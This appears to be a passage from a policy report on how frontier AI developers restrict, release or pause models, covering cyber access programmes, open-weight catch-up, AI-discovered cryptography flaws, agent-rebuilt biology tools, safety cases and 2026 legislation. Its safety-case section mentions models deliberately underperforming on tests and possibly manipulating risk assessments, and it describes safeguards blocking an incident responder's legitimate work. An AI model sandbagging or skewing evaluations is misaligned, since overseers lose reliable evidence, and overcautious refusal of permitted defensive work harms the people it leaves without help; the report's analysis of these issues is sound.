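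Google had promised wider access "as soon as possible" without naming a date. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that consumers needed a subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the US. The defenders had a 13-day head start, which is long enough to find flaws and to notice if the model causes trouble in real use, but many software makers would struggle to fix serious flaws in that time.

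### How much time restriction buys

A restriction helps only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, most obviously from an open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It therefore trailed the Claude models by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

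AISI counted the lag from the closed model's release, so it includes the restricted stage. Subtracting that stage gives the time everyone can use the protected version before attackers can download a similar model without protections.

| Restricted stage | Length | Time left with a 4-month lag | Time left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, until wider release | 13 days | 3.6 months | 6.6 months |
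| Mythos Preview, until Fable 5 | About 2 months | About 2 months | About 5 months |
| Mythos models without cyber safeguards, up to 5 December | About 8 months | None since early August | None since early November |

A longer restricted stage gives the chosen partners longer exclusive access to the model, but it leaves everyone else less time to use the public version before an open model matches it. The last row counts from Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since released stronger Mythos models, and the count starts again with each one, so restricting the newest version can still help after attackers have a model as capable as the first.

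Repairs take up much of this time. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, usually gives a software maker 90 days to release a fix, then gives users 30 days to install it before publishing the details. A flaw that a partner reports on the first day could therefore take 120 days to deal with, the whole of a four-month lag. A flaw reported two months later would be dealt with after six months, which is soon enough if the lag is seven months but two months too late if it is four. Partners should therefore start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

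Organisations outside the programme can use the restricted stage to install updates, replace systems that no longer receive them and limit what an intruder could reach. After the wider release, they can also check their own code with the protected model. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

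The margin could be shorter than the table suggests. Within weeks of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, from a rival company, became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. An attacker who steals a closed model or gets past its safeguards also doesn't have to wait for an open one.

Open models could also take longer to catch up than AISI's figures suggest. AISI cautioned that the figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that the open model Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tests in July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. If so, a restricted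 model might keep its lead for longer than one on general sale, because imitators can't train on its answers.

### Restricting what a model has found

A developer may also have to restrict a discovery. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations will probably have to replace the affected methods instead of patching them. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the US post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

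The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

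Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could share the details with other cryptographers without putting anyone at risk. Full details of the newer weaknesses, however, might let attackers exploit them before most organisations had switched.

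Secrecy probably won't last, since two companies have already made such discoveries separately and others know from the announcement that there is something to find. But without a warning, few organisations would hurry to replace cryptography that appears to work. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing theirs several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the statement. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind in ordinary cyber skills. If the gap were the same in cryptography, people might use open models to find the same weaknesses before the two companies had finished, and slower organisations would have even less of a margin. This comparison is rough, because AISI warned against applying its result to other abilities.

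### Rebuilding a restricted biological tool

Specialised AI models can design proteins or other molecules, and some of their developers publish a paper but keep the code and weights private, for commercial reasons or to limit misuse. AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools. For *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues gave four agents a published description, training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, with no internet access. They scored each rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's score.

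| Tool | Original code and weights | Best agent's average with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed molecular design tool | Private | 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Public | 110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | Public | No clear reproduction | $31 |

A score above 100% doesn't mean the tool is better, because the agents optimised for that one measure. On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about as well as the original only by returning protein structures that were already known. The original training code also scored zero under the same limits, so 12 hours on one processor may not have been enough for anyone.

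Publishing less of the method made only a modest difference. With just the paper's abstract, the agents averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN, compared with 92.2% with the full text. But they may have remembered some of the method, since ProteinMPNN's code has long been public and 17 of the 24 attempts showed signs of recall. The private tool provides better evidence because only 3 of 24 attempts showed such signs. However, its test mainly checked whether the molecules were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may have no useful or harmful effect.

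The results still weaken the case for relying on private code. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN with the full paper, so refusals by closed models would not stop a determined user. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black similarly warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by building or modifying harmful biological tools. Data may be easier to control than methods. The agents in the study received ready-made training data, and someone who had to collect rare or restricted data would have a much harder job.

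### Who is left out

Nearly all the named launch partners of Project Glasswing are large companies, and several of them compete in AI. They could secure their own products first and learn early what the next generation of models can do. Google's rules also favour large organisations, because one without its own security team can't meet the requirement that only internal teams use the model.

The best reply is that repairs reach more people than access to the model does. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small firms that would never have found it. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. This reply is strong for widely used software but weak for a hospital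 with an old booking system that only its own staff maintain. Developers could help such organizations by giving model access to security firms that work for many small clients, though each firm would then need access to many clients' systems.

Safeguards can also leave defenders without help in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model, on its own machines. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Willison argues that constraints meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. Willison, who had supported the restriction of Mythos Preview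 in April, adds that Fable 5 would not proofread the article.

Anthropic has since widened its cyber verification programme, so that security teams can apply for advanced abilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as the Mythos models. This answers part of the objection, but only for teams that apply before an attack, because a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for a background check. Keeping an open model ready is a sensible precaution that also lets the company keep sensitive records on its own machines, but the model may be months behind the one the attacker is using.

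Developers could also offer an emergency route for victims of attacks. Attackers would try to use it by posing as victims, so developers could limit it to explaining logs and captured attack commands, and continue to block requests for new attacks. Hugging Face's log analysis was this kind of work.

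## How the decision to release, restrict or stop is made

Before even the first stage of a release, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the tests often don't settle that question. For example, after its 2025 biology trial gave an unclear result, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, but it could also have delayed the release or limited the model to a few users.

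### Who decides

At Anthropic, specialists assess the models and draft a risk report, and colleagues look for gaps in the reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one exception, requiring the board and the trust to approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

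The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, usually makes the final decision. Employees provide a partial check, because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted risk report and any employee can anonymously report a breach of the policy. But risk reports appear only every three to six months, so many releases happen between reports.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, approves the threat models, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders then accept or reject the recommendation.

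### When a policy calls for a delay

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may not release a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the company's critical threshold if Meta could not reduce the risk. Amazon promised to apply safeguards to a model that crossed a threshold, but set no condition for halting development. METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and found that nine included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development.

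Many of these conditions are worded loosely enough for the company to avoid acting on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a company promises to stop when the risk becomes "severe" but doesn't say how it would measure that, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

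### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic used to have one of the firmest commitments. Its first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise.

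Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

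Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
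- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation seems likely. The leading companies have been releasing comparable models within weeks or months of one another, so clear evidence of a long lead would be rare. A single careless competitor would cancel the other commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

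Critics objected to the broken promise as much as to the new policy. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had invited people to hold the company accountable. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

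Anthropic is right that one company's pause might achieve little. But its promise to pause mattered most in the situation it now gives as its reason for dropping the promise, when stopping would hurt the company because others had not stopped. Any employee, investor or government that relied on the promise has reason to trust the next one less. If Anthropic had kept the promise until a rival actually put it in that situation, outsiders could at least have judged whether the reason was good.

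### The inability argument

A company that wants to go ahead needs an argument that connects its test results to safety. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. The simplest kind for an AI model is the inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it can't do the harm. For an attack on a company's network, it might run as follows:

1. To do the harm, an attacker would need the model to perform a task that the attacker could not otherwise manage, such as breaking into a well-defended network.
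2. A model that could perform this task would pass the test.
3. The testers drew out at least as much of the model's ability as any attacker could.
4. The model failed the test by a clear margin.
5. Better tools and further training will not close that margin before the next test.

Therefore, the model does not make the harm significantly more likely.

This argument depends on the model failing the test. It worked well for early models, which failed by such a wide margin that moderate mistakes in testing made no difference. As models improve, that premise stops being true. This happened for cyber attacks when GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest cyber range in every run.

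When a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, testers can build a harder test, but it may be harder than the attack they are worried about. A model could then fail the test and still carry out the attack, even though the argument for its safety assumes that any dangerous model would pass. A developer that keeps raising the difficulty to get another failure no longer has a good reason to call the model safe.

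The argument can also fail without anyone noticing if the model underperforms on purpose or the testers use too small a token budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that protections must cover more than the abilities a test has demonstrated, but that nobody can be certain how much more.

Once a developer can no longer show that a model is unable to cause a given harm, it has to argue that the model will not cause that harm in practice. For misuse, it must show that people can't reliably get past the safeguards or steal the weights. For harm the model might cause on its own, Anthropic's policy at first allows a simple argument that relies heavily on the model's limited ability. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer has to restrict what the model can access, monitor it, and provide evidence that it does not tend to deceive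 or sabotage.

Safeguards are a weaker basis for release than a model's inability to do harm, because their protection depends on how often people try to get past them. If a model can't do something, it doesn't matter how many people ask. But if safeguards stop all but one attempt in 1,000, and 2,000 people each make one independent attempt in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86% (1 − 0.999^2000). Actual attempts aren't independent, because one person who finds a way through can tell the others. The developer therefore also has to detect successful attempts and respond before they lead to serious harm.

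Capable models also make the evidence less trustworthy. Anthropic notes that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, its readers must consider whether those systems manipulated the results. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report already included Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

That report judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026. Anthropic supported this with eight claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Two others were that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's protections would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

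In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

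METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion for a reason that probably won't hold for later models. If the next model has much stronger covert abilities, updating the test scores in the same report would not be enough to support a low estimate of risk. Anthropic lists as a related limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

For this relatively lightweight review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge how well it supported its conclusion but could not check the underlying records. METR had far more access for a second review, of the risk that AI might speed up AI research too much. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those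 models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

Even with that access, the evidence was hard to interpret. METR reported that much of what Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

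That sounds close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. But Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold would not be crossed if other sources of progress slowed so much that, even with AI's help, the overall pace was no faster than before. This is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering either of its promises to delay.

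### Legal duties before release

A company can rewrite its own policy but not the law. By December 2026 the European Union and California had rules in force for developers of the most capable models, and New York and Illinois were about to follow.

| | From when | Testing | Publishing and reporting | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Light tests during development and a full risk assessment before release | Safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators in most cases |
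| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer's own published framework sets the tests | Risk summary by the time of release; regular summaries on internal use to the state; serious incidents within 15 days | No required audit |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The developer's own published framework sets the tests | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | No required audit |
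| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so that they do not run out of thresholds when a model passes every test. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

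The state laws mainly require disclosure. California requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, but does not prescribe a particular test. The framework has to cover internal use, so a company can't avoid the law by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. But developers send their summaries on internal use to the state, so the public may never see them.

If a company's published promises are binding, it has a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for creating a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both the framework and the withdrawal of the company's pause commitment as necessary for flexibility.

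New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company covered, though the damage to its reputation might matter more. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but an annual audit will often come after a release. None of the three state laws requires a company to get official permission before it trains or releases a model.

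### Amodei's plan

Several proposals in 2026 would have changed how release decisions are made. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each leading developer. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would have let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. The rules would have applied to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations by companies that earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

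In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

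Under the plan, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block internal training and use as well as releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.

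The other two principles concern speed. One would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. The other would slow progress across the industry. Amodei had earlier considered a cap on computing power for capabilities research, but now prefers to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security. In *AI*, a commentary on the plan, Parekh (2026) describes the combination of mandatory testing and capability thresholds as close to a licence to train.

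A waiting period slows research by less than its full length, because staff can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *s* times as fast, then in a wait of *w* days they do what would have taken *w/s* days with the new model, so they lose *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 90-day wait sets them back 18 days if the new model would make them 25% faster, and 45 days if it would make them twice as fast. The rule therefore slows companies most when a model is a large improvement, which is also when testers most need time.

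Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei says it may get longer. By the same formula, Anthropic would lose less than three days of research by waiting that long for a model that is 25% faster. Two weeks is half the time deemed appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU code. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for thorough outside testing and some repairs.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A company can evidently slow down without a rule requiring it to, but the company then decides when to slow down and for how long.

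### Objections to the plan

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford licensed testers and resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can, and limits on progress could help the leading companies keep their lead. The June proposal exempted small developers, but a challenger would have come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

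However, the plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be necessary. Sacks's objection is a good reason to keep developers from choosing the testers or setting the thresholds, but it doesn't show that outside testing is unnecessary.

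Anthropic's own lobbying had given critics reason to be suspicious. In October, Calvin criticised a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better, and by November was calling for a federal law that would mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas.

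Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that developers need to stop and that the plan's 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that it would take six more generations of Claude for self-improving AI to reach the level of concern. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's own recommendation. The formula above suggests that the real delay would be shorter in both cases.

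The choice of capability thresholds over computing caps is also open to dispute. A cap is easy to check but applies equally to safe and dangerous models, while a threshold rewards companies for making their models safer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a well-run risk-based system to be ideal, but warns that such a system works less well under a malicious or incompetent government because assessing risk is subjective. The project also proposes rules on how companies divide their computing power. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as safeguards were shown to work. According to Parekh, they named no government role and no means of enforcement.

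Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it, so Congress would need enough votes to override the veto.

Even if a law passed, officials would need tests good enough to justify blocking a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal from June for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk, set thresholds or run the institutions that assess models. Amodei's plan depends on the same missing details. An agency that blocked a training run would have to defend its decision with capability tests that models can saturate within months, and a company that disagreed would probably know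 more about the model than the agency.
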